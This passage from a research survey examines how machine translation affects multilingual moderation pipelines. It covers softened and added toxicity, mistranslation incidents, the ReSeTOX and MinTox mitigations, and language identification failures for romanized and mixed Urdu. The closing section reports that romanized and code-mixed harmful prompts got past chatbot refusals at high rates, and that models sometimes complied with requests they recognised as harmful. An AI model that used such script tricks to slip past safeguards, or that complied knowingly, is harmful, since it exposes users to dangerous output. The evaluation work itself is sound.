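GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4 are old models, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a pipeline built in 2026 would perform, but softening still happens.

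In *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation*, Ge, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried to translate harmful posts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore, into Chinese, Malay and Tamil without weakening them. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4o mini over three other models and gave it examples that people had selected for keeping the original tone. Raters then scored 200 translations from 1 to 5 for meaning and tone. Chinese averaged 3.83 and Malay 4.09, close to the scores for the hand-picked examples. Tamil averaged 2.49, and raters described softened insults, polite substitutes and text that was "overly sanitized" even when the meaning was right.

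Only two people rated the Tamil, and the hand-picked Tamil examples scored just 3.30, so the low figure may partly reflect strict raters. People also softened the text. Ge and colleagues report that the volunteers who prepared the examples, who worked in the public sector, applied stricter moral limits when writing their own translations. A model trained on human translations may learn to soften text in the same way. Some researchers now try to prevent this in the prompt, as in *'Ghaib in Translation' aka Unseen Harm* (2026), a study of Urdu hate speech in which the translators were told not to soften or sanitise. Such an instruction may restore a rude tone, but it cannot tell the model what an unfamiliar word means.

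Slang remains hard for much stronger models. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested leading mid-2026 models on 572 comments from Chinese social media. A translation failed if it did not convey the comment's cultural meaning, feeling and intent. Each model translated every comment twice, once with the post and any parent comment and once without them. The table gives failure rates in per cent for models that reasoned before answering.

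| Model | With the conversation | Comment alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.5 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.4 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, trained on social media | 17.7 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.7 | 36.9 |

The last column applies to a simple pipeline, which translates each message without the surrounding conversation. A company that screens millions of comments may prefer a small model with no reasoning step because it costs less, but without reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B failed on 46% of the comments it translated without context. The medium-sized model trained on social media did better than several far larger ones, so a builder may gain more from the right training data than from a bigger translator.

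Wu and colleagues started with 40,000 comments and kept the ones that were difficult to translate, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary traffic. They also screened out sensitive material, which left slang but little or no abuse. A failed translation could be stronger or weaker than the original. The model that scored the translations agreed with human judges on success or failure only 77% of the time. The results still make it unlikely that better models alone have solved the problem, since a translator that misses a harmless nickname or joke will probably miss a slur from the same community.

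*Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) tested vocabulary closer to that in Chan's data. It asked a small set of models to define queer slang in 1,024 English sentences. The models fell short of human performance and did worse when given neither the sentence nor any hint about the subject. This is a problem for the classifier as well as the translator, because the classifier may misinterpret English slang even when the translator finds the right equivalent.

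Standard measurements can miss toxicity that translation removes. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) notes that translation can obscure toxicity as well as introduce it. But *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, measures only the increase in toxicity from source to translation. It concludes that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source, but this holds only for added toxicity, because the measure does not count a dropped slur as an error.

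*Benchmarking Machine Translation on Chinese Social Media Texts* (2026) lists acceptable English versions of each slang term, 6.6 on average, and measures how often a translation preserves the term's meaning. A safety team could do the same with slurs, threats and drug names in the languages it covers. Unlike BLEU, this score would fall sharply when a translator turned "burn the shop" into "close the shop". The list would need frequent updates because people invent new codes to get around moderation.

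### How much does it matter overall?

At first glance, the audit of the MultiJail safety test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that softening is a minor problem. MultiJail has 315 English prompts, most of them harmful, with versions in nine other languages. Native speakers rated all 945 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali, judging 40 (4%) poor or unintelligible and finding noticeable problems in another 66. That is surprisingly many for a dataset described as the work of native translators.

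Zhang and colleagues looked for poor translations among the prompts with the largest unexplained differences between languages. They found six, four in Bengali and two in Chinese, compared with about two expected by chance. In Bengali, a request to hot-wire a car became a question about warming one, and a question about selling drugs to children became one about medicine. In Chinese, a request for help drugging someone's drink became a question about secretly drinking it.

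These errors arose in translation out of English, so they don't show how often translating into English would soften a message. A translator who finds no good Bengali word for "hot-wire" may have no trouble putting Bengali slang for stealing a car into English.

The test data can also contain these errors, which can make a safety system look worse than it is. A chatbot that answers the question about warming a car may be marked as failing to refuse a harmful request. Similarly, a pipeline that accurately translates the faulty Bengali prompt and lets it through would be marked as missing a harmful prompt, although both the translator and the classifier worked correctly. A builder who measures recall with such a test could blame the pipeline's translator for a mistake in the dataset.

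Mistranslation may not fully explain even the clearest case, the hot-wiring prompt, which produced an unusually large safety gap in seven languages. In Thai, one of the seven, the gap was almost as large as in Bengali, but the Thai rater did not mark the translation as poor. Zhang and colleagues also asked native speakers about 30 prompts with perfect translation scores and extreme gaps, and 12 turned out to have a cultural or conceptual mismatch. Five of those 12 kept their meaning but came across differently, for example as less threatening or less specific. A translation can therefore soften a request without containing an error that a quality check would catch.

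The audit also helps explain why translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the prompt-specific safety gap. Poor translations had a larger average gap than good ones, 0.58 against 0.13 on the study's scale, but only 40 of the 945 translations were poor, so they had little effect on the correlation across the whole set. Automatic scores are also a weak way to find poor translations, because their average correlation with the native speakers' ratings was only 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese.

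A translator with a 4% error rate, which most users would consider very good, could still make a pipeline miss harmful messages much more often. Suppose translation into English removed the harm from 40 in every 945 harmful messages, and the classifier caught 10% of those and 95% of the rest. Recall would fall from 95% to 91.4%, and the system would miss 86 harmful messages in a thousand instead of 50, a 72% increase.

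The rate of softening probably depends on the kind of text. MultiJail's prompts are mostly complete sentences that ask for something directly, and few use slang. People wrote the Italian posts and the Korean suicide posts for others who shared their vocabulary, and some of the Korean writers were deliberately hiding their meaning. Important errors affected up to 27% of the most serious Korean posts, and GPT-3.5 caught 24% fewer hateful Italian posts after translation. Both figures come from old translation systems, but a company that moderates social media should expect a higher rate of softening than one that screens plainly worded requests to a chatbot.

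## Harmless messages that turn threatening in translation

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a Facebook photo of himself smiling beside a bulldozer, captioned with an Arabic greeting meaning "good morning". Facebook's translator reportedly turned it into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, and Israeli police arrested the man. According to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), the police told the news agency AFP that they had detained a Palestinian on suspicion of incitement and released him when the suspicion proved false. The account of the mistranslation comes from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, and the police would neither confirm nor deny it.

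In this case, people relied on a translation, and no English classifier was involved. Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. The photo seems to have made the translation more believable. Magid (2017), in *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*, explains that police connected the translation with the bulldozer in the photo, a type of vehicle that attackers had used before.

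Accounts of the cause differ. Magid reports that only one letter separates the colloquial greeting from "hurt them", while Arab News reports no apparent similarity between the two. In Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017), readers of the linguistics blog identified the word as short for a colloquial blessing, roughly "may God give them a good morning". Some thought the translator had confused it with a similar verb meaning "slaughter" or "hurt", and one found a rare dictionary sense, "to attack in the morning". These are guesses, but in all of them the translator gave a real word the wrong meaning.

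In October 2023, Instagram's English translation of a user's profile added the words "Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom", according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. The original profile contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God". The user was checking an error that a friend had described, and said it lasted at least three hours. Meta apologised for what it called "inappropriate Arabic translations".

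The Arabic phrase translated correctly on its own, as the technology news site 404 Media reported, so the error depended on the words around it. Gabriel Nicholas, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that the translator must have picked up the association from its training data. Six days after the error came to light, Meta had not explained it or said which model caused it. Nothing published shows that this translation reached a safety classifier, but if it had, flagging it would have been reasonable.

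Even a name can become offensive in translation. In January 2020, Facebook's Burmese-to-English translator turned the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, into "Mr Shithole", according to a Reuters report quoted in Language Log's *President Shithole*. Facebook said that its system had no Burmese entry for the name and that the translation was a guess.

### Wrong words and invented ones

*Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a translator can add toxicity. In a mistranslation, an offensive word replaces something in the source, as when the English "gangly" became a Catalan word for "bastard". In a hallucination, the offensive word corresponds to nothing in the source, as when the team's French translation of "I love being chubby" contained a vulgar noun.

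To tell these apart, the team measured how strongly each word of a translation depended on the source. A translation model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on both the source sentence and the part of the translation it has already written. A method called ALTI+ estimates the influence of each. It measures how much every token contributes to the output of each layer of the network, then combines the layers to trace the influence back to the original tokens. This gives each source token, and each token already written, a share in the choice of the next word. The source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares:

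source contribution to word t = r(t,1) + r(t,2) + … + r(t,n)

Here r(t,s) is the share of source token s, and n is the number of source tokens. If three source tokens have shares of 5%, 30% and 10%, the source contribution is 45%, and the other 55% comes from the translation so far. The token with the largest share, here the second, counts as the one the new word translates.

A low source contribution suggests that the model is continuing its own sentence instead of translating. This seems to have happened in the Instagram error, since "are fighting for their freedom" is a fluent continuation with no basis in the profile. However, nobody outside Meta could measure the source contribution in that case.

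Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues treated a source contribution below 40% as a sign of likely hallucination. Among toxic words that translated a description of a person, 45.6% were above that threshold, which suggests that mistranslation causes much of the problem. But only 54.8% of the harmless words were above it, so the threshold would also mark 45% of harmless words as likely hallucinations. The average source contributions were almost identical, at 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for harmless ones. The measure supports the view that both mistranslation and hallucination occur, but it can't reliably show which one caused a particular error.

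The team also measured how much the translation of a description varied when only the noun beside it changed, for example from "parent" to "friend". They used Gini impurity, the chance that two translations picked at random differ. With 30 nouns, a value above 90% requires at least 11 different translations of the same description. Among descriptions with translations this unstable and a low source contribution, 0.60% had a toxic translation, twice the overall rate of 0.30%. Flagging every such case would catch 22% of the toxic translations, but more than 99% of the flags would be wrong. The team recommends using the two measures together to explain errors, not to detect them.

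### The 2022 baseline

Researchers at Meta and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya used a version of NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences into 164 languages. The sentences came from HolisticBias, a dataset that fills templates such as "I am a [description] [noun]" with nearly 600 descriptions of people. The researchers then flagged translations that contained a term from a list of offensive words in the target language. None of the English originals contained a listed term, so every flagged translation counted as added toxicity.

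Rates ranged from 0% to 5%, depending on the language. The upper limit is partly artificial because the team had removed languages above 5%, attributing their high rates to faulty word lists. All but 13 of the remaining languages were below 1%. Six were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. Four of these had little training data, but Tswana and Indonesian met the study's definition of well resourced.

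Sentences about sexual orientation had an added toxicity rate of 1.5%, followed by gender and sex at 0.7% and ability at 0.4%. The highest rate, 3.0%, was for made-up words included as a test. This fits the explanation that translation systems guess at unfamiliar words. Terms that small communities use for themselves may be nearly as unfamiliar to these systems as invented ones.

The same description could also be translated offensively in one sentence and harmlessly in another. HolisticBias has about 780 sentences for each description. For "queer", the toxic mistranslation appeared in 374 of those sentences in Kinyarwanda, 218 in French and 24 in Catalan. A builder who tests a group's name in one or two sentences could easily miss the error.

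A language's general translation quality score did not predict its rate of added toxicity (the correlation was −0.06, indistinguishable from zero). However, the quality scores came from a different set of texts, and unreliable word lists would also hide a real relationship.

Native speakers checked every flag in a sample of languages. Almost all were correct in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque, but 36% were wrong in Western Persian and 59% in Simplified Chinese. Some of the differences between languages therefore come from the lists, not the translator.

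### Rates for translation into English

A pivot pipeline translates in the opposite direction, for which there is less evidence. In *No Language Left Behind*, Costa-jussà and colleagues reported results in both directions for a set of formal sentences. *Seamless* (2023), which describes Meta's speech translation models, did the same for speech translated into text, using a word list and a classifier called MuTox. *Omnilingual MT* has the newest figures, from March 2026, for four systems and 207 languages. The table gives the percentage of translations flagged for added toxicity.

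| System | Detector | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200 (2022 test) | Word list | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | Word list | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 | MuTox classifier | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| NLLB-200, 3B version (2026 test) | OmniTOX classifier | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| OMT-NLLB | OmniTOX classifier | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| OMT-LLaMA | OmniTOX classifier | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-3-27B | OmniTOX classifier | 0.25 | 0.06 |

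The Seamless averages cover only the language pairs in which translation added some toxicity, so the averages for all pairs would be lower.

The oldest and newest tests both included NLLB-200 but got opposite results. In 2022, its rate was three times as high when translating out of English as when translating into it. In 2026, a version of the same model had a rate about 16 times as high into English as out of it. The reversal probably comes from differences in the detectors and test texts rather than from the translator.

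A word list can count a correct translation as added toxicity when it matches the English insult but not the original one. When *Seamless* tested the lists on transcribed speech, they caught 31% of toxic utterances in English, 3% in Arabic, 1% in Hindi and none in Mandarin. In the 2022 test of NLLB-200, translations into English were flagged at least once for 200 of the 201 languages, but the average was fewer than three flags per language. The test used the same sentences in every language, so the English list may have kept flagging the same few words in correct translations.

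OmniTOX compares toxicity scores for the source and the translation, after adjusting for each language's usual score on harmless text. It flags a translation if the increase is unusually large and the translation's toxicity probability is above 20%. If the classifier is more confident in English than in other languages, as classifiers often are, more English translations will exceed 20%. The developers set the threshold for an unusual increase so that about 5% of harmless sentence pairs would exceed it, so some flags are probably noise.

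The test sentences were also mostly neutral, so the rates are probably too low for messages about identity or conflict. In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) built about six million sentences about groups of people, in English and seven other languages, and found added toxicity rates of up to 2.3% in translation. Translation into English can also confuse one group with another. In an example from *Seamless*, a Spanish sentence about having Zoroastrian friends became one about Austrian friends when the grammar was masculine and Romanian friends when it was feminine.

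A reasonable estimate for ordinary text is that translation into English makes 0.1% to 1% of harmless messages look toxic. The upper end is the rate used in the earlier calculation, where false alarms rose by 44%.

### Repairs that can remove real threats

Two methods reduce added toxicity while the translator runs, without retraining it. Both build on beam search, in which a translator develops several candidate translations at once and keeps the most probable.

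García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà (2023), in *ReSeTOX*, change the model's internal state when a detector finds toxicity in a partial translation. They make one small adjustment to the stored values that determine how earlier words affect the next one, and then score the candidates again. The adjustment aims to reduce this quantity:

α × toxicity loss + (1 − α) × faithfulness loss

The toxicity loss falls as the model gives more probability to words the detector classifies as harmless. The faithfulness loss rises as the model moves away from its original predictions. α sets the balance between the two losses. "Faithfulness" here means closeness to the model's original translation, which may have been wrong.

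ReSeTOX cut added toxicity by 57% across 164 languages. García Gilabert and colleagues report that it kept 99.5% of translation quality, but they measured this on formal sentences with almost no added toxicity to repair. For sentences in six languages that did need repair, similarity to the source fell by about 5%. Some repairs were correct, such as replacing a French insult with the word for "stinky". Others dropped the word, turning a "shaggy veteran" into a "veteran".

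MinTox, a simpler method described in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation* (Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues, 2023), first translates the text normally and checks the result against a word list. If the list flags a word but the source looks clean, MinTox bans that word and translates again. It removed between about 25% and 95% of added toxicity, with the best results for written output. For speech translated into English text, the rate of added toxicity fell from 0.223% to 0.014%.

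The developers used the same word lists to repair the translations and to measure the improvement, so the improvement may be overstated. *Seamless* also checked MinTox with the separate MuTox classifier. On speech translated into English text, toxicity fell 80% by the word list, from 0.10% to 0.02%, but only 7% by MuTox, from 0.27% to 0.25%. A translator that can't use one offensive word may choose another that isn't on the list. It may also produce nonsense, as when a Catalan translation turned a hearing-impaired girl into a "girl of the herring".

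Both methods become risky when a safety classifier depends on the translation. As described, ReSeTOX reacts to toxicity in the translation without checking the source, so it could tone down a correctly translated threat. MinTox checks the source, but its protection is limited by the quality of the word list for the source language.

The recall figures from *Seamless* allow a rough estimate of how many abusive messages MinTox could soften. If a translator rendered 1,000 abusive Hindi messages correctly, the English list would flag about 310 of the translations, while the Hindi list would match about 10 of the originals. MinTox would then treat at least 300 correct translations as errors and search for versions without the offending words. The recall figures come from transcribed speech, and the new versions might still be hostile enough to flag. Even so, MinTox could soften nearly a third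 of the abusive messages to fix an error that affects perhaps one harmless message in a hundred. The risk is smaller in Russian, where the list found 46% of toxic utterances.

Before training, developers also remove sentence pairs in which only one side looks toxic, because they think such pairs teach the translator to add toxicity. But if the list of toxic words for a language misses its slurs, this filter also removes pairs that translate those slurs correctly. The translator then has fewer chances to learn what the slurs mean and may soften them later.

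A service that displays translations has a good reason to use MinTox, because an insult added in translation can offend people and usually does more harm than one left out. A safety pipeline can avoid most of MinTox's risk by sending the classifier the unrepaired translation, even if readers see the repaired one.

### Whose messages get flagged

Average rates hide how unevenly these errors affect users. Someone whose everyday greeting, religious phrase or word for their own community triggers added toxicity may run into it repeatedly, while someone who writes standard, formal sentences may never have a message flagged because of it. NLLB-200 produced a toxic French version of "queer" in 28% of sentences. If a translator into English got a group's name wrong that often, a person who used the name in ten messages would have about a 96% chance of at least one toxic translation, assuming the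 errors are independent, which is only roughly true.

Messages in which people speak well of their own group can still become toxic in translation. In the 2022 study, templates expressing love or hate produced toxic translations much more often than most other templates. People often talk about themselves by saying "I love being" followed by a description. If the translation replaced an unfamiliar description with an insult, a classifier could easily flag the message as abuse.

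Dialect speakers face a similar problem. The greeting in the 2017 case was colloquial, and machine translation systems tend to be trained on more formal text. Aliya Bhatia, also at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told 404 Media that Meta has too little training data for some Arabic dialects. An independent review of Meta's moderation during the 2021 conflict in Israel and Gaza had already recommended improving staff skills in Arabic dialects, the BBC reported. The review found that Meta's actions appeared to have harmed Palestinian users' freedom of expression, but it found no intentional bias. It covered moderation in general, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from translation.

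The affected users also have difficulty correcting the error. They know what they wrote, but they may never see the English translation that caused the flag, and a human reviewer may see only that translation. In the 2017 case, the police realised their mistake only while questioning the man they had arrested.

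## Urdu in two scripts, mixed-language text and dialects

Some non-English text skips translation, or comes out with many of its words unchanged, and the English classifier then has to score text in a language it may handle poorly. Urdu is a useful test because its roughly 246 million speakers write it formally in Nastaliq, a style of the Perso-Arabic script, and informally in Latin letters, often mixed with English.

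### How a message escapes translation

*Code-Switching as a Safety Failure Mode in Large Language Models* (Jamil and Rafi, 2026) gives this example of a message that a safety system should flag: "Mujhe lagta hai main jee nahi raha, bas wait kar raha hoon." The writer feels that they are waiting instead of living, which can be a sign of suicidal thoughts. The sentence is romanized Urdu with one English word, "wait".

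Language identification can mistake this sentence for English because all the letters are Latin and "main", the Urdu for "I", is also an English word. A pipeline built like X-Guard would then send the sentence untranslated to the classifier, which recognises little except "main" and "wait".

Most identifiers also return one label for the whole message. Urdu is at least a mostly correct label for this sentence. But an English message with a few Urdu words can reasonably be labelled English, and the Urdu words then go untranslated, even if they are the ones that matter. X-Guard's segment-by-segment translation avoids this only when the system detects the mixture.

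Text can also skip translation when the language identifier has low confidence. Romanized Urdu looks much like romanized Hindi, so the identifier may split its confidence between them and give neither a high score. The builder has to choose a default for such text. Treating it as English is cheap and fast, but then the messages that are hardest to identify go untranslated. Translating all uncertain text costs more and will sometimes put ordinary English through a translator.

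Even a correct label doesn't guarantee a translation. A dedicated translation model trained on Urdu in Nastaliq has seen few of these Latin spellings. It can also mistake an unfamiliar word in Latin letters for a name and copy it, so in the worst case the output is still romanized Urdu.

A language identifier can label a dialect correctly but too broadly. For example, it may label a message in Moroccan Arabic as Arabic. The translator then treats the message as Standard Arabic, and may mistranslate words that exist only in the dialect or leave them untranslated.

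### How often language identification fails

Language identification is close to solved for clean text in a distinctive script, but much less reliable for romanized text. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a benchmark of Indian languages, the best earlier systems identified nearly 99% of sentences in native scripts and just over 80% of romanized ones. Spelling is a large part of the problem. Romanized Urdu has no standard spelling, and the word for "complete" is spelled *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn* in both Urdu and Hindi.

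Benton and colleagues at Google Research trained a simple classifier on text that a program had romanized with deliberately varied spellings. On a separate development set, the share of romanized sentences it labelled correctly rose from 42.8% to 64.6% for Urdu and from 59.9% to 85.7% for Hindi. Tamil, which resembles its neighbours less, was already at 93.9%. Adding some romanized text from the web to the training data brought accuracy on the full benchmark to 92.2%.

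Confusing Urdu with Hindi may do little damage, since speakers of one largely understand the other and a translator that handles romanized Hindi may produce usable English from romanized Urdu. Mistaking Urdu for English is worse, because the text is then never translated. The Google experiments can't show how often this happens, since English was not among the possible answers. They also used full sentences from Wikipedia, while chat messages are shorter and messier.

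An earlier system scored 96.0% on sentences that a program had romanized but only 80.4% on sentences that people had romanized. A builder who tests a pipeline on machine-romanized messages will probably overestimate how well it identifies real ones.

Confidence thresholds can prolong the problem. Developers who collect text from the web often discard sentences that a language identifier can't label with confidence, which removes a lot of romanized text. They then train later identifiers on collections that contain little of it. One of the two web collections that Benton and colleagues examined had no romanized Urdu at all.

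Language identifiers make mistakes with Arabic-derived scripts as well as Latin. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, found that identifiers mistook Malay and Javanese for Arabic when the text used Arabic-derived letters. *ILID* (2025) reports weaker results for Urdu, Kashmiri and Sindhi, which share a script, even without romanization. A pipeline would still translate misidentified text, but it would give the translator the wrong source language.

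Messages that mix languages are even harder to identify. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) reports results for five identifiers on mixed text in ten language pairs. An answer counted as correct only if the identifier's two most probable languages were both right. Most scores were near zero, and the best was 16%, for Basque mixed with Spanish. Every identifier scored below 1% on English mixed with Hindi. The identifiers often found one of the two languages, but they were strongly biased towards dominant languages such as English. A bias towards English is the one most likely to make a pipeline skip translation.

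Informal writing lowers language identifiers' scores even when it doesn't mix languages. Ojo and colleagues report that one of the strongest identifiers fell from an F1 of 94.1 on professionally translated sentences to 59.2 on tweets, and another fell from 93.3 to 71.8. A builder who chooses an identifier by its score on clean text may therefore find that it performs worse on a social network.

Labelling each word separately works much better. Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *MixLID*, trained a word-level identifier that covers 111 combinations of language and script. It labelled 93.2% of words correctly on one mixed-language benchmark, compared with 33.6% to 71.6% for three earlier tools. Its training data included other examples from the same collection, which probably helped, but it also scored 94.5% on a second benchmark, compared with 85.6% for the best earlier tool.

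Most of the improvement came from training on mixed-language examples. The same model trained only on single-language text labelled 53.8% of words correctly on the first benchmark. The tests covered pairs such as Spanish-English and Indonesian-English but no Urdu or Hindi, so the accuracy for romanized Urdu is unknown. At 93.2% accuracy per word, a ten-word message would have about an even chance of at least one wrong label if errors were independent. A pipeline could tolerate many of those errors unless they fell on the word that conveys the threat.

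### Five models on Urdu and its English translation

The most direct evidence on Urdu comes from *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026), the study mentioned earlier in which translators were told not to soften the text. It used about 4,550 posts from five datasets: three in Nastaliq, one in romanized Urdu, and one mixing romanized Urdu with English. Five language models each labelled every post as hateful, offensive or normal, then translated it into English and labelled their own translation.

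The table gives percentages of posts. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Label changed | Harmful only in English | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.0 | 2.4 | 15.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3 | 3.6 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9 | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.6 | 9.9 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3 | 6.5 | 20.8 |

Kara-Isitt and colleagues call the middle column "Missed-in-Urdu" and interpret it as harm that a model recognises in English but misses in the original. On that reading, the results favour a pivot, because translation would recover between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts.

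The name assumes that the English label is right, but the translation could have added the harm, as with the "good morning" post, or the model could flag English more readily. The study has no matching measure for posts that a model flagged only in Urdu, where translation may have removed the harm. The last column combines those posts with ones that moved between "hateful" and "offensive", so it gives only an upper limit on their share, from 11.6% for Gemini to 21.7% for Qwen.

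For Gemini, another result in the study narrows the range. The researchers ran a Stuart–Maxwell test, which checks whether the totals for the three labels differ between the two versions. Let *b* be the number of posts that were harmful only in English and *c* the number that were harmful only in Urdu. The test statistic can't be smaller than this:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Gemini's statistic was only 9.63, and *b* was about 195 (4.3% of 4,545 posts). A value that low requires *c* to be between roughly 140 and 260, or about 3% to 6% of posts. Switching Gemini from Urdu to English therefore removed about as many flags as it added. The other models' totals shifted more, and the same calculation is less informative for them. Kara-Isitt and colleagues report that Qwen and Llama moved especially many posts from harmful in Urdu to normal in English.

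When a post flagged in Urdu loses its flag in translation, the translation may have softened it or may have corrected a false alarm. The datasets include human labels that could help settle which, but neither measure uses them. In the paper's one comparison with those labels, annotators had marked 1,216 posts as hateful that all five models called normal in the original. Even Qwen had only about 450 posts in the "Missed-in-Urdu" group. Either the models miss far more hate than the measure captures, or many of the human labels are wrong. The researchers give one example of a wrong label, a post defending a religious minority that annotators had marked as hate, but they haven't reviewed the rest.

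The study's control doesn't help much either, because it used English posts, which needed no translation, so no label could change. The researchers take the 0% as evidence that their pipeline worked, but it doesn't show how often a model changes its label when someone rewords a post in the same language. Some of the changes in the table may come from ordinary sensitivity to wording, and paraphrased English posts would have given a better baseline.

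### When the translators disagree

Each model did its own translation, so a changed label could reflect either a poor translation or an inconsistent judgement. To separate the two, Kara-Isitt and colleagues retested three models on 125 posts with two independent translators, Google's and a small version of NLLB-200. The table shows the percentage of labels on the translated posts that differed from the label on the original.

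| Model | Own translation | Google | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.4 | 12.0 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6 | 12.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8 | 15.2 | 24.0 |

Google's translations gave results close to those from the models' own translations, which supports the conclusion that self-translation didn't cause the instability. But labels based on the Google and NLLB versions agreed only 76.8% of the time for Gemini and 86.4% for Claude, with GPT-4o in between. For Gemini, switching between Google and NLLB changed the labels on 29 of the 125 posts, more than the 16 that changed between the originals and Gemini's own translations.

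The weaker translator, NLLB, also seems to have removed harmful meaning more often than it added it. When Claude labelled NLLB's translations instead of its own, it changed its label on 24 posts rather than 12, but the number it flagged only in English fell from four to two. Other changes rose from eight to 22 for Claude and from 14 to 24 for GPT-4o. Translation that softened the posts would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small and some of these posts may have moved between "hateful" and "offensive".

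A "Missed-in-Urdu" rate therefore applies only to the model and translator it was measured with. A rate measured with GPT-4o's own translations doesn't show how much adding NLLB would help a pipeline.

### Is romanized and mixed text safer?

In the Urdu study, romanized and mixed posts had the most stable labels for every model. Kara-Isitt and colleagues suggest this is because Latin-script Urdu shares more words and word fragments with English. They call the pattern suggestive because each condition has only one dataset, and the mixed dataset was built for emotion detection, not for harm. About 40% of the posts behind the headline figures were in Latin script, so those figures understate how unstable the labels were for posts in Nastaliq.

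Stable labels do not show that a pipeline is safe, because a model that misses a threat in both the original post and its translation also gives a stable label. Labels would also look stable if a translator returned a romanized post unchanged, since the model would label the same text twice. Translation can also change less of a mixed-language post, because some of its words are already English.

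To measure recall directly, Jamil and Rafi wrote 400 messages about suicidal thoughts, distress, threats and manipulation, each in English, in mixed Urdu and English, and in fully romanized Urdu. Three bilingual speakers checked that the versions matched. The researchers then asked seven models whether each message contained a safety risk. This table gives recall in per cent for the 100 messages that expressed suicidal thoughts indirectly.

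| Model | English | Mixed | Romanized Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95 | 78 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 96 | 81 | 91 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 96 | 89 | 96 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 96 | 62 | 79 |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | 97 | 69 | 88 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 30 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91 | 59 | 77 |

Every model did worst on the mixed version, which counts against the overlap explanation. If English words helped models understand Urdu, mixed messages should have been easier than fully romanized ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was tested in both studies. Its labels were most consistent on Latin-script posts in one, but it missed 41% of the mixed messages about suicidal thoughts in the other. Hateful posts may contain blunter vocabulary that is recognizable in any form, whereas the meaning of messages about suicidal thoughts depends on the whole sentence.

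The results look less uniform across all four categories. Haiku's recall fell from 40% in English to 17% in both Urdu forms, but GPT-4o Mini's rose from 72% in English to 80% in romanized Urdu. Jamil and Rafi write that recall was consistently highest in English, but their table contradicts this for three of the seven models. The benchmark also has no harmless messages, so a model that flagged Urdu more readily in general would seem safer than it was. The team also cleaned up the most irregular spellings, so the test messages are tidier than what real users write.

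The benchmark used no translator, but its results give a rough idea of how much recall falls when messages pass through untranslated. With a perfect translator and Haiku as the judge, a pipeline would catch 81% of the suicidal messages it translated and 30% of the mixed ones left untranslated. For every 10% of mixed messages that skipped translation, recall would fall by about five points. With GPT-4o Mini as the judge, translating romanized messages would not improve recall in this category and might lower it across all four categories.

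### Romanized prompts and the chatbot behind the filter

Because the chatbot usually receives the original message, its refusals are a second line of defence. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested this defence by giving three chatbots of about eight billion parameters 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages and measuring how often the chatbots failed to refuse.

Romanization made models much less likely to refuse prompts in languages with their own scripts. Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 15% of prompts in ordinary Hindi and 99% in romanized Hindi. For Korean, Aya Expanse's rate rose from 14% to 98%. Prompts that mixed English with another language had less extreme rates but got past refusals in more languages. The rate for Yoruba mixed with English was 62% on Aya and 82% on Llama, and for Guaraní it was 42% on Aya and 46% on Llama.

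Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the five models in the Urdu study, where its labels were steadiest on Latin-script Urdu. Romanized Hindi and romanized Urdu are similar enough to confuse language identifiers, so a difference between the languages is unlikely to explain the conflict. The Urdu study asked the model to label posts, while the other study recorded whether it would answer requests. A chatbot can recognise a request as harmful and still comply with it, and Ifebi and colleagues found signs of this inside the models they tested.

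The highest rates probably overstate the danger. Any reply that an automatic judge didn't classify as a refusal counted as a failure, so a harmless answer from a chatbot that misunderstood romanized Korean would count too. The judge worked in English, and the team translated replies in other languages for it, so the measurement has the same weaknesses as other English-pivot pipelines. A program romanized the text, and its spellings may differ from those people use.

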